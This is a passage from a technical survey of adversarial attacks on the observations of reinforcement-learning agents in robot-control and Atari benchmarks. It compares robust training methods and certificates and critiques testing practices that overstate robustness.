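| Walker2d | 2,908 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | 2,511 | −513 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

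Without the penalty, ATLA did not clearly beat SA-PPO on any robot. Outside Hopper, it led only on Walker2d with an LSTM, by less than 1.5 standard errors. Adding the penalty to the LSTM agents raised the worst return by 45 percent on Hopper and 93 percent on HalfCheetah, and more than quintupled it on Ant, but made no difference on Walker2d.

Ant's observation has 111 coordinates, compared with 17 or fewer for the other three robots. An attacker that must choose 111 numbers at every step learns slowly, so the agent may face only weak attacks during training. The smoothness penalty doesn't depend on that attacker.

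It is less clear how much training against an attacker contributes to the combined method, because the study includes no agent that had the LSTM and the penalty but trained without an attacker, and because the ATLA agents trained for longer than SA-PPO on every robot except Ant. Alternating training was also unsteady. On Hopper, the combined agent's return under RS fell from 3,181 after 80 percent of training to 2,244 at the end.

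### Off-policy agents and stronger attackers

PPO discards each batch of experience after using it. Off-policy algorithms reuse stored experience, so they need far fewer steps. One example is soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the agent for keeping its actions random. ATLA is poorly suited to off-policy algorithms because the attacker has to learn against the current agent, and the stored experience comes from earlier versions of it.

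Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, proposed a method called VALT that needs no separately trained attacker. They prove that the attacker's value of a state is the agent's value under attack with the sign reversed. A critic that learns the agent's value on the assumption that the attack continues can therefore also guide the attacker. In one version, VALT-SOFT, the attacker shows observation ŝ with a probability proportional to

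exp( −V(s, ŝ)/α ),

where V(s, ŝ) is the value of the true state s when the agent acts on ŝ, and α controls how strongly the attacker prefers harmful observations. With α = 5, an observation that leaves a value of 90 is about seven times as likely as one that leaves 100. The other version, VALT-EPS, mixes the worst observation that a gradient search finds with random ones.

For comparison, they trained PPO and SAC agents with the smoothness penalty, which they call Robust-PPO and Robust-SAC. They used PPO networks with an LSTM where the existing code offered them, so Robust-PPO's network may differ from the original SA-PPO's. They trained SA-RL attackers with PPO and, separately, with SAC. The last column of the table covers all their attacks, including PA-AD, a learned attacker that chooses how to push the agent's action. Each figure is a mean over 20 episodes.

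| Robot and agent | Clean | SA-RL trained with PPO | SA-RL trained with SAC | Worst attack return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Robust-PPO | 5,613 | 2,839 | 3,715 | 2,839 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 10,985 | 936 | −51 | −51 |
| HalfCheetah, Robust-SAC | 6,350 | 3,197 | 2,026 | 2,026 |
| Hopper, Robust-PPO | 3,617 | 1,528 | 3,686 | 1,528 |
| Hopper, SAC | 3,199 | 3,034 | 2,979 | 2,979 |
| Hopper, Robust-SAC | 3,237 | 2,952 | 2,990 | 2,947 |
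| Walker2d, Robust-PPO | 4,323 | 4,101 | 293 | 281 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 5,866 | 1,911 | 2,143 | 337 |
| Walker2d, Robust-SAC | 5,840 | 5,645 | 5,432 | 5,180 |
| Ant, Robust-PPO | 5,543 | 3,196 | 4,965 | 3,196 |
| Ant, SAC | 6,583 | −725 | −1,953 | −1,953 |
| Ant, Robust-SAC | 6,790 | 1,045 | 3,171 | 68 |

The Robust-PPO results on Walker2d show that a learned attacker can be far from optimal. The agent kept 95 percent of its clean return against attackers trained with PPO but only 7 percent against attackers trained with SAC. The standard deviation against the SAC attackers was 900, about what would result if the robot withstood the attack in one episode out of 20 and scored around 80 in the others. Vanilla PPO's worst return on this robot was 540, so the smoothness penalty gave no measurable protection against the strongest attackers.

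PPO sometimes produces a better attacker than SAC. On Hopper, the attackers trained with SAC did not reduce Robust-PPO's return, while those trained with PPO cut it by more than half. All the SA-RL attackers of 2021 were trained with PPO, so that year's results for SA-PPO may be too high, though the error may not be the same size for other agents as it was on Walker2d.

For SAC agents, how much the penalty helped depended on the robot. On Walker2d it raised the worst return from 337 to 5,180 with almost no loss of clean return. On Hopper it changed little, because plain SAC already kept 93 percent of its return. It helped on HalfCheetah and Ant, but Robust-SAC still kept only 32 percent of its clean return on HalfCheetah and 1 percent on Ant. The penalty also lowered clean return on HalfCheetah by 42 percent, close to the 49 percent that SA-PPO lost there in 2021.

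These tests compare agents trained with the penalty alone with ATLA agents trained with the penalty for twice as many steps, a comparison that was missing in 2021. The ATLA agents had somewhat higher worst returns on HalfCheetah (3,504 compared with 2,839) and Hopper (1,806 compared with 1,528), but both gaps are below two standard errors. On Ant, the ATLA agent was clearly worse (2,408 compared with 3,196). In these tests, training against a learned attacker therefore added little benefit beyond that of the penalty.

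VALT improved on Robust-SAC on HalfCheetah and Ant, where the penalty was weakest. Its better version had a worst return of 4,647 on HalfCheetah and 2,757 on Ant, and both agents also used the penalty. On Walker2d, the VALT agents did not use the penalty, and the better one's worst return was 4,981, slightly below Robust-SAC's.

In both of VALT's best results, the most damaging attack was a gradient attack on the agent's critic. That attack did more damage than every learned attacker against 7 of the 20 agents based on SAC. Nakanishi and colleagues attribute its strength to the critic's estimate of long-term return, which for VALT already includes the effect of future attacks.

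## SA-DQN on Atari games: clean scores, certificates and stronger attacks

An Atari agent chooses among a few discrete actions, so an attack at any step has an effect only if it changes the chosen action. An attack on a robot, by contrast, can shift its motor commands by any small amount. For some Atari agents, researchers can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the action, and the proof also holds against learned attackers. The best examples are SA-DQN agents, which are trained with a penalty that keeps the preferred action ranked above the others for every frame an attacker could produce within the budget.

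Zhang and colleagues tested SA-DQN on four games. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and in Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In BankHeist, a car robs banks in a maze while police chase it, and in RoadRunner, a bird flees from a coyote. The budget was 1/255 in both training and testing.

### How the PGD attack works

The standard attack on these agents is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Let b be the agent's choice at the true frame s. The attacker turns the Q-values at a perturbed frame ŝ into probabilities with the softmax function,

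P(b|ŝ) = exp Q(ŝ, b) / Σₐ exp Q(ŝ, a),

and adjusts ŝ repeatedly to make b less probable:

ŝₖ₊₁ = proj( ŝₖ − η · sign ∇P(b|ŝₖ) ).

Each step moves every pixel up or down by η, whichever lowers the probability of b, and proj moves any pixel that has left the box back into it. The attack changes the agent's action if another action ends up with the highest Q-value.

If η is ε/10, the step size that Sun and colleagues used, ten steps are just enough to move a pixel from its true value to the edge of the box. With 50 steps the search can also change direction, so it may find perturbations that a ten-step search misses. But the objective is still only to make b lose its lead in the current frame, regardless of which action replaces it or what happens later in the game. A 50-step test can therefore show that ten steps were too few, but not that the agent has a weakness only a planning attacker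 would exploit.

An attack that changes the agent's action doesn't always lower its score. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, noticed that agents sometimes scored slightly higher under PGD than without it. On Freeway the gains are within sampling error, but the paper's explanation is plausible: the original action may not have been the best one, and PGD does not look for the worst replacement.

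Even this crude attack defeats vanilla DQN agents. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because DQN training only pulls each Q-value towards its target, so the best action may lead by very little, whereas training an image classifier pushes the correct label's score well above the others. They used 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.005, slightly above 1/255, to try to force a randomly chosen output from a Pong agent and an image classifier of similar design. The attack succeeded on all attempts against the agent and on 15 percent of attempts against the classifier. The SA-DQN penalty encourages a larger lead for the best action, which ordinary DQN training does not.

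### Scores at the trained budget

The table gives mean scores at a budget of 1/255. The figures come from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 tests over 50 episodes, except those for vanilla DQN on RoadRunner, which Oikarinen and colleagues measured over 20. The "adversarial" agents trained with half of their frames under attack. The last column is the action certification rate, the share of steps at which it is proven that no attack within the budget can change the chosen action.

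| Game and agent | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, vanilla | 21.0 | −21.0 | – | 0% |
| Pong, adversarial | 10.1 | −21.0 | – | 0% |
| Pong, SA-DQN PGD | 21.0 | 21.0 | – | 0% |
| Pong, SA-DQN convex | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway, vanilla | 34.0 | 0.0 | – | 0% |
| Freeway, adversarial | 25.4 | 0.0 | – | 0% |
| Freeway, SA-DQN PGD | 33.9 | 23.7 | – | 0% |
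| Freeway, SA-DQN convex | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist, vanilla | 1,308 | 56 | – | 0% |
| BankHeist, adversarial | 1,126 | 9 | – | 0% |
| BankHeist, SA-DQN PGD | 1,245 | 1,006 | – | 0% |
| BankHeist, SA-DQN convex | 1,235 | 1,232 | 1,235 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner, vanilla | 43,390 | 0 | – | 0% |
| RoadRunner, adversarial | 22,944 | 14 | – | 0% |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN PGD | 34,032 | 20,402 | – | 0% |
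| RoadRunner, SA-DQN convex | 44,638 | 44,732 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

The convex agents lose little clean return. They match the vanilla agent on Pong, score about the same on RoadRunner, and lose 6 percent on BankHeist and 12 percent on Freeway. The PGD-trained agents lose almost nothing on Freeway and 5 percent on BankHeist, but about 22 percent on RoadRunner.

Under attack, the convex agents do better than the PGD-trained agents on every game except Pong, where both kinds win every match. The PGD-trained agents lose 19 percent of their clean return on BankHeist, 30 percent on Freeway and 40 percent on RoadRunner, even though they trained against the same kind of search. "SA-DQN" can therefore refer to two agents that differ greatly in robustness, and most later tests that name the solver use the convex one. On all three robots tested in 2020, however, the SGLD-trained agents had higher returns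 under the worst attack than the convex ones.

An older method avoids the loss on Freeway. Fischer and colleagues trained one network to play and a second, robust one to imitate it. Their agent scored 32.9 on clean frames and 32.5 under attack, though the attack used only four PGD steps. The agent did far worse than SA-DQN on two other games, with clean scores of 239 on BankHeist and 12,107 on RoadRunner.

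Oikarinen and colleagues came closer to avoiding the drop in clean score with RADIAL-DQN, which scored 33.2 on Freeway without an attack and 33.4 under PGD. Like SA-DQN, it penalizes other actions that might overtake the chosen one, but it multiplies each penalty by the gap in Q-value between the two actions. If the chosen action has a Q-value of 5.0, an action at 4.9 gets a weight of 0.1 and an action at 2.0 gets a weight of 3. An attacker who swaps two nearly equal actions does little harm, and RADIAL gives such swaps little weight. SA-DQN requires the same lead in both cases, which may be why it loses more of its clean score. RADIAL's result shows that an agent can resist PGD at this budget without losing 12 percent on Freeway.

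### What a certificate proves

Convex relaxation gives lower and upper bounds on each Q-value over all frames in the box. If the chosen action's lower bound is above the upper bound of every other action, no frame in the box can change the choice. The calculation does not depend on how an attacker searches, so the result holds for any attack confined to the box, including PGD and trained attackers.

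If every action in an episode without attacks has a certificate, then an attacked episode with the same random events will be identical and earn the same score. Perturbing the first frame can't change the first action, so the game moves to the same second state. The second action also has a certificate, so the third state is the same, and so on to the end.

No attacker within the 1/255 budget can therefore reduce the convex agents' scores on Pong and Freeway in the tested episodes. The guarantee covers only the states in those episodes, but the scores never varied over 50 episodes, so there is little reason to expect different results in others. The guarantee also doesn't show that an agent plays well. An agent that always pressed the same button would have a certification rate of 100 percent, so the rate is informative only alongside the clean score.

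The certificates do not rule out a successful attack on BankHeist. If an episode has 1,000 decisions, a certification rate of 98.4 percent leaves about 16 without a certificate. An attacker who changes one of them may take the game into states that never occurred in the clean episodes, where the certification rate could be much lower. Liang and colleagues raise this objection to step-by-step certificates in general, because an action that looks safe now can lead to states that are easy to attack later.

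The averaged version of the 2020 theorem gives a useful limit only if an attacker can change fewer than about 1 percent of the actions. The certificates don't rule out changes to 1.6 percent of them, so the theorem gives no useful limit here.

On RoadRunner, more than half of the actions have no certificate, so the certificates provide almost no guarantee about the score. The agent may still be robust, because the bounds from convex relaxation are wider than the true range of the Q-values, and an attack may be unable to change many of the uncertified actions either. For example, the PGD-trained Pong agent has a certification rate of zero but never lost a point under PGD. Training with convex relaxation makes a network both smoother and easier to bound, and the certification rate reflects both effects.

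SA-DQN's certification rate on the same game can vary between studies. Oikarinen and colleagues found rates of 97.6 percent on BankHeist and 60.2 percent on RoadRunner, compared with 98.4 and 47.5 percent in the original tests. The agents' clean scores are similar in the two studies. The rates may differ because of the bounding method, the states the agents happened to visit, or both.

### Greedy Worst-Case Reward

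Oikarinen and colleagues wanted a score that reflects the worst an attacker could do over an episode and doesn't depend on how well any attack works. Computing the true worst case is impractical because finding the actions an attacker can cause in a single frame is already a hard problem, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with episode length.

Their substitute, Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC), plays one episode as follows:

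1. Convex relaxation gives a lower and an upper limit for the Q-value of each action.
2. An action counts as possible if its upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit of any action.
3. The agent takes the possible action with the lowest Q-value at the true frame.
4. The game moves on, and the program adds up the rewards.

Suppose the Q-values for up, stay and down are 5.0, 4.8 and 3.0, with limits of 4.7 to 5.3, 4.4 to 5.1 and 2.6 to 3.5. The highest lower limit is 4.7. Only up and stay can reach that value, so they are the possible actions, and GWC takes stay because its Q-value is lower. If up were the only possible action, it would have a certificate, and GWC would take it.

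GWC is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true worst case. It may count actions that no real perturbation could cause, which can make it too pessimistic. But it chooses among the actions by the agent's ordinary Q-values, which assume that the attack stops after the current step, so it can also be too optimistic. Robust Sarsa shares this weakness, and like Robust Sarsa, GWC would miss the trap in the earlier example of the robot near a drop.

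To check GWC, Oikarinen and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search that tries every sequence of possible actions. They used a task small enough for both methods, reaching the first reward in Freeway within 80 frames. GWC matched the search in every episode at three budgets. At two other budgets it matched in 37 of 40 episodes and overestimated the worst-case reward in the other three. These results are encouraging, but the task is so short that an attacker has little time to steer the agent into a state that lowers its reward later.

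For SA-DQN at 1/255, GWC equals the clean score on Pong and Freeway because every action has a certificate. On BankHeist it is 1,197, which is 97 percent of the clean score. On RoadRunner it is 0, although the same agent scored 44,300 under PGD.

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that GWC is a better guide to robustness than the certification rate. On Pong, RADIAL-DQN has certificates for only 89 percent of its actions, but its GWC is a perfect 21, and it resists larger attacks than SA-DQN. The certification rate counts all action changes equally, whether they would lose a point or make no difference, while GWC accounts for the consequences. But only certificates can prove that an attack will fail.

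The second value network in Liang and colleagues' WocaR, Q_w, avoids this short-sightedness. It learns to satisfy

Q_w(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ of Q_w(s′, a′) ],

where a′ ranges over the actions that an attacker could cause in the next state s′. Unlike GWC, this network assumes that the attack continues. With the wider set of actions from convex relaxation, the exact solution would be a lower bound on the agent's return under any attack. In practice a neural network only approximates that solution from sampled experience. In tests on two robots, its estimates rose and fell with the return under attack but were on a different scale, so they can't serve as a guaranteed score.

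### PA-AD at the trained budget

At a budget of 1/255, a learned attacker has the most room to lower the score on RoadRunner. SA-RL is poorly suited to attacking Atari agents because it would have to choose a value for every pixel. It did little damage to vanilla DQN agents, and on Pong it reduced the score only from 21 to 20 at a budget of 0.0002, about one twentieth of 1/255. PA-AD learns which action to force and uses a gradient search to find the pixel changes. At the same budget of 0.0002, it made the vanilla Pong agent lose every point.

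Sun and colleagues ran PA-AD on the SA-DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues had released for RoadRunner and BankHeist, the two games without full certificates. All the attacks except random noise used 30 steps of PGD to find each perturbation. MinBest has the same objective as the PGD attack of 2020. MinQ is designed to make the agent take the action with the lowest Q-value, and MaxDiff is designed to change the action probabilities as much as possible.

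| Attack at 1/255 | RoadRunner | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46,440 | 1,237 |
| Random noise | 45,032 | 1,236 |
| MinBest | 40,422 | 1,235 |
| MinBest with momentum | 43,856 | 1,233 |
| MinQ | 42,790 | 1,237 |
| MaxDiff | 45,946 | 1,236 |
| PA-AD | 38,652 | 1,237 |

PA-AD cut the RoadRunner score by 17 percent, a drop of about six standard errors. MinBest cut it by 13 percent. The difference between the two attacks is only 1.2 standard errors, so planning may have added nothing here. The score did not fall in the 2020 test with 50-step PGD. MinBest and the PGD test have the same objective, so their different results may come from the step size or other details of the search.

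The next table combines these results with the certificates and GWC for the convex agents. The range in the second column covers the two measurements of the certification rate.

| Game | Steps without a certificate | GWC | Lowest score under any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0% | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 0% | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist | 1.6–2.4% | 1,197 | 1,232 |
| RoadRunner | 40–53% | 0 | 38,652 |

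On BankHeist, three kinds of evidence suggest that an attacker can do little at this budget. On RoadRunner, the worst-case score could be anywhere from 0, the lowest possible, to 38,652. The learned attacker's failure makes the upper end more credible but doesn't rule out a better attacker.

The games were also easier than usual. Sun and colleagues point out that the SA-DQN agents observe a single frame instead of the usual stack of four, and choose from 6 actions instead of the full 18 (on Pong, 4 instead of 6). This leaves the attacker fewer pixel values to change and the agent fewer wrong actions to choose from.

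For a harder test, they trained agents on BankHeist in the usual configuration with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy directly, as PPO does. Adding the smoothness penalty lowered the clean score by 16 percent, from 1,228 to 1,029. Under PA-AD at 1/255, the regularized agent scored 836 and the vanilla agent 436. The regularized agent still lost 19 percent of its clean score at a budget where SA-DQN lost nothing. Both the algorithm and the configuration changed, so the comparison doesn't show which made the agent easier to attack.

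### Budgets of 3/255 and 5/255

Certificates at 1/255 do not cover larger perturbations. Oikarinen and colleagues tested SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents, both trained at 1/255, under 10-step PGD attacks with perturbations of up to 5/255.

| Game and agent | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
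| Freeway, SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Freeway, RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

SA-DQN's score can fall sharply with a small increase in the attack budget. On Pong, it wins every point at a budget of 3/255 but loses nearly every point at 5/255. On RoadRunner, it keeps 44 percent of its clean score at 3/255 and 7 percent at 5/255. On Freeway and BankHeist, it keeps more than 90 percent even at the largest budget.

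The BankHeist result looks much worse under a learned attacker. Liang and colleagues tested several agents at 3/255 with 10-step PGD, a single-step version of MinBest, and PA-AD.

| Game and agent | Clean | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, vanilla | 21.0 | −21.0 | −9.7 | −19.0 |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.7 |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| Pong, WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 19.7 |
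| BankHeist, vanilla | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
| BankHeist, WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

On BankHeist, SA-DQN keeps 94 percent of its clean score under PGD but only 39 percent under PA-AD, so testing with PGD alone would have shown almost no weakness. On Pong, the learned PA-AD attack lowers SA-DQN's score by about two points, and the agent still wins comfortably.

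PGD lowered the vanilla agent's score more than PA-AD did on both games, so PA-AD is not always the most damaging attack. An attacker that can change nearly every action has little need to plan. Planning helps against a regularized agent, which can be misled only in some frames, because the attacker has to steer the game towards those frames.

WocaR-DQN keeps 62 percent of its clean BankHeist score under PA-AD. Liang and colleagues attribute its advantage over SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN to training that accounts for future attacks, whereas the other two methods only make the network's choices steadier. The results fit that explanation, but WocaR also weights its smoothness penalty by state, and the Atari comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

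The BankHeist figures are odd in two ways. The table gives SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN the same PGD result, 1,176 ± 63. Two different agents are unlikely to share both a mean and a standard deviation, so one entry may be a copying error. SA-DQN's clean score of 1,245 ± 14 also matches the PGD-trained agent of 2020 rather than the convex one, although Liang and colleagues say SA-DQN uses convex relaxation. If the PA-AD result comes from a PGD-trained agent, the convex agent might score higher against PA-AD. Neither problem affects the large gap between scores under MinBest and PA-AD, which appears for all three robust agents.

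The A2C tests by Sun and colleagues support the same conclusion, though less strongly. On BankHeist at 3/255, their agent with the smoothness penalty scored 786 under MinBest (76 percent of its clean score) and 644 under PA-AD (63 percent). The vanilla agent fell to 284 under PA-AD.

### Changes outside the box

All these tests limit the change to each pixel, but many ordinary changes exceed the limit. Brightening a frame by 5 percent of the full range changes every pixel by about 13/255. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel can change the pixels at the edge of a white object on a black background by 255/255. A person could read either frame as easily as the original.

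Korkmaz reported in 2021 and 2023 that adversarially trained agents are more sensitive than vanilla ones to some changes of this sort. These changes include low-frequency ones, which vary slowly across the image, and several that do not depend on the agent, so an attacker can make them without access to its network. Liang and colleagues cite these findings as a limitation of agents trained with smoothness penalties.

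Defenders of these methods can reply that the training was never claimed to give robustness to such changes. The SA-DQN penalty covers the box around each frame, and its certificates apply to an explicit budget. Oikarinen and colleagues limit their claims for RADIAL in the same way, and warn that terms such as "certified defense" and "robustness" may give non-experts too much confidence. They don't call RADIAL a certified defense, because training with bounds gives no certificate for data the agent has not yet seen.

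The reply addresses the charge that the agents fail to deliver what their designers claimed, but not the finding that they are more sensitive than vanilla agents. If the penalty had no effect outside the box, regularized and vanilla agents should be about equally sensitive there. Extra sensitivity would be a drawback of the training, like a loss of clean return. Someone whose camera is more likely to face changing light than an attacker might be better off with the vanilla agent.

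Robust training does not make agents worse at handling some kinds of unfamiliar input. Oikarinen and colleagues trained vanilla PPO and RADIAL-PPO agents on 200 levels of three games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, then tested them on the full range of levels without an attack.

| Game | Training levels, vanilla | Training levels, RADIAL | Full range, vanilla | Full range, RADIAL |
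|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | 30.2 | 28.0 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Coinrun | 8.3 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Jumper | 8.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

RADIAL lowered scores on the training levels by 7 to 24 percent. On the full range of levels, agents trained with and without RADIAL scored the same on Fruitbot and Coinrun, and the gap on Jumper is less than two standard errors. These are not SA-DQN agents, and they were tested on new levels, not on brighter or shifted images of old ones. The results are compatible with Korkmaz's, since robust training may affect how an agent handles new situations differently from how it handles altered images.

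The SA-MDP also allows sets of admissible observations other than the box. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that RADIAL could be extended to rotations or changes in color and brightness, using existing methods for bounding a network's response to them. The designer would still have to choose the set of changes in advance, and a certificate for one set would not apply to another.

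## Testing practices that overstated robustness

An attack test gives only an upper limit on an agent's worst-case return, so even a careful test tends to overstate its robustness. Several common practices overstate it further. Some are poor choices about which figures to report, which anyone with the full results can easily correct. Poor choices about which attackers and agents to train are more serious because correcting them takes new experiments.

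### Averages across attacks

Sun and colleagues tested robust robot agents with random noise, maximal action difference (MAD), Robust Sarsa (RS), SA-RL and PA-AD. They highlighted the agent with the highest average return across these five tests as the most robust. In the table, "ATLA" refers to the 2021 agent that combines a learned attacker, a memory and a smoothness penalty.

| Robot | SA-PPO, average | SA-PPO, worst | ATLA, average | ATLA, worst |
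|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,685 | 856 | 2,245 | 1,232 |
| Walker2d | 3,259 | 1,042 | 3,178 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,213 | 2,512 | 4,879 | 2,576 |
| Ant | 2,855 | −1,296 | 3,745 | 220 |

On Ant, SA-PPO's average return is two thirds of its clean return, even though PA-AD reduced its return to −1,296. An attacker who can run PA-AD has no reason to use random noise instead.

The average also depends on how many weak attacks the tester includes, even though the agent's robustness stays the same. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) reports two more attacks on SA-PPO on Ant, which left returns of 4,805 and 4,079. Adding those two raises the average from 2,855 to 3,308. Dropping random noise from the original five lowers it to 2,322.

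Averaging can also change the ranking. On Walker2d, SA-PPO beats ATLA on the average score but loses on the worst-case score, though the gaps are only 1.1 and 1.6 standard errors, so neither ranking is reliable. Averaging has a clearer effect on HalfCheetah, where ATLA leads by 52 percent on the average score but by only 64 points, about 0.3 standard errors, on the worst-case score.

Averaging scores across attacks can also understate a gain in robustness. On the Atari game BankHeist, at an attack budget of 1/255, the smoothness penalty raised an A2C agent's average score across five attacks only from 972 to 986, but nearly doubled its worst score, from 436 to 836.

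Sun and colleagues' own training method, which alternates between updating the agent and updating a PA-AD attacker, had the highest average return and the highest worst-case return on all four robots, so their main conclusion does not depend on averaging. Li and colleagues, like the 2021 researchers, avoided the problem with averaging by reporting the lowest return under any attack next to the individual results.

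### Attacks that fail

An attacker can always leave the observations alone, so an agent's worst-case return cannot exceed its clean return. Yet SA-PPO's return on Ant was 4,805 under the critic attack and 4,292 on clean observations, a gap of about nine standard errors. The attack therefore failed, and its result gives no information about what a competent attacker could do.

Attacks often fail to lower an agent's return much. The 2021 tests put SA-PPO through six attacks on each of four robots. In 10 of those 24 tests, the attack raised the return or lowered it by less than 2 percent. On Ant, the average return under the six attacks was 4,076, only 5 percent below the clean return, while SA-RL alone cut it by 41 percent. Saying that SA-PPO "withstands most attacks" would be accurate for these results but would tell readers very little about its robustness.

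Running an attack on the vanilla agent is a simple check of the attack's strength. On Ant, the critic attack lowered the vanilla agent's return by 13 percent, from 5,687 to 4,934, whereas SA-RL lowered it to −872. An attack that barely affects an agent known to be fragile is too weak to support a claim that a regularized agent is robust. Passing this check isn't enough, though, because an attack can work well on vanilla agents and fail on regularized ones. MAD cut the vanilla agent's return on Ant to 1,759 but left SA-PPO with 4,662, again more than its clean return.

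### Retained fractions

The retained fraction, an agent's return under its worst attack divided by its clean return, favors agents with low clean returns. In the 2021 tests on HalfCheetah, it ranked SA-PPO above ATLA, at 83 percent to 78 percent, but ATLA's return under its worst attack was 4,806, 59 percent higher than SA-PPO's 3,028. ATLA's clean return was also 70 percent higher. SA-PPO's return under its worst attack was 43 percent of the vanilla agent's clean return of 7,117.

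Adding PA-AD makes the contrast sharper. SA-PPO then keeps 69 percent and ATLA 42 percent, although their worst returns are almost equal.

Li and colleagues define robustness as the relative change in return under attack. On Ant, their agent trained directly against the strongest adversary lost less than 4 percent of its return, while BAR-PPO, trained against a milder one, lost 44 percent. BAR-PPO still earned 71 percent more under its worst attack (2,825 compared with 1,648). Li and colleagues report both the returns and the relative change.

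The fraction's more basic defect is that it changes when a constant is added to the return. Adding 1,000 points to every HalfCheetah episode, whatever the robot did, would raise SA-PPO's fraction in the 2021 tests from 83 to 87 percent. For agents whose return can fall below zero, the fraction has no natural floor and is hard to interpret. Reporting the clean return and the worst return under attack, for both the regularized agent and a well-tuned vanilla agent, avoids all of these problems.

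### Attackers with poor training or the wrong settings

A learned attacker is also trained with reinforcement learning, and this training often fails. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers on Walker2d with 216 combinations of learning rates and other settings. They apparently attacked the vanilla agent, since they compare the results with its published return of 1,086 under SA-RL.

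| Return left by the attacker | SA-RL settings | PA-AD settings |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 1,000 | none reported | about 10% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 1 of 216 | about 10% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | most | not given |

The vanilla agent's clean return is 4,472. A tester who trained one SA-RL attacker with settings picked at random from this grid would probably have concluded that the agent keeps about 90 percent or more of that return under attack. The best SA-RL attacker reduces it to 24 percent of the clean return, and PA-AD reduces it to 18 percent.

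The histogram also gives a rough idea of how many attackers a test needs. Fifty settings drawn at random from the 216 would include the one successful SA-RL setting only 23 percent of the time. For PA-AD, drawing about 14 settings gives a 95 percent chance that at least one pushes the return below 2,000, and drawing about 29 gives the same chance of a return below 1,000. These numbers are for a fragile agent, and a regularized agent probably takes more attempts.

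The 2021 researchers used 100 to 200 attackers per agent and searched learning rates from 0.3 to 3 times those used in training. Sun and colleagues reported the result for the strongest of 50 PA-AD attackers. Even a large search can miss a weakness if every attacker uses the same algorithm. On Walker2d, Nakanishi and colleagues' regularized PPO agent scored 4,101 against SA-RL attackers trained with PPO but 293 against those trained with SAC, so testing with PPO attackers alone would have overstated its return under attack 14-fold.

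Attack settings that work well against one agent may work poorly against another. In their importance-sampling paper, Andam and colleagues compared five agents across 432 PA-AD attacks and found little similarity between the most effective settings for different defenses. A tester who tunes the attacker on a vanilla agent and reuses the settings on SA-PPO therefore gives SA-PPO an advantage. In their paper on the theoretical bound, they trained attackers separately for each agent and noted that earlier studies used far fewer attackers, such as 30, 50 or 216.

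Sun and colleagues may have introduced this kind of imbalance. They say their SA-RL attackers used the settings that a grid search had found best for vanilla PPO, but their SA-RL figures for SA-PPO and ATLA match the 2021 figures, which came from the search over 100 to 200 attackers. If they tested their own agents only with the vanilla PPO settings, those agents faced a weaker SA-RL attack than SA-PPO and ATLA did.

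A large search for the strongest attacker can also understate robustness, because the lowest of 200 averages will be low partly by chance. For SA-PPO on Ant under SA-RL, the standard error over 50 episodes is 158 points. If all 200 attackers were equally strong, the lowest average would still fall about 430 points below the true average. Running the strongest attacker again on new episodes removes this bias and takes little extra computation.

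Andam and colleagues recommend reporting conditional value at risk (CVaR) as well as the worst case. CVaR at level α is the average return under the strongest fraction α of attacks. With 432 attackers and α = 5 percent, it is the average of roughly the 22 lowest returns. They suggest a small α where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where performance against a broad set of attacks also matters.

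CVaR is steadier than a minimum, so one lucky batch of episodes is less likely to decide a ranking. But it partly measures how easy it is to train a successful attacker. Suppose one SA-RL setting out of 216 leaves the agent with a return of 1,086 and all the others leave it with 4,000. The worst case is 1,086, while CVaR at 10 percent is about 3,870. The worst case is the relevant figure for an adversary who needs to find a good setting only once.

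### Figures copied between papers

Training hundreds of attackers takes a lot of computation, so researchers often reuse published results. Sun and colleagues' comparison includes 20 attack results for SA-PPO, five on each of four robots. Sixteen match the 2021 figures exactly, including the standard deviations, and only the four PA-AD results are new.

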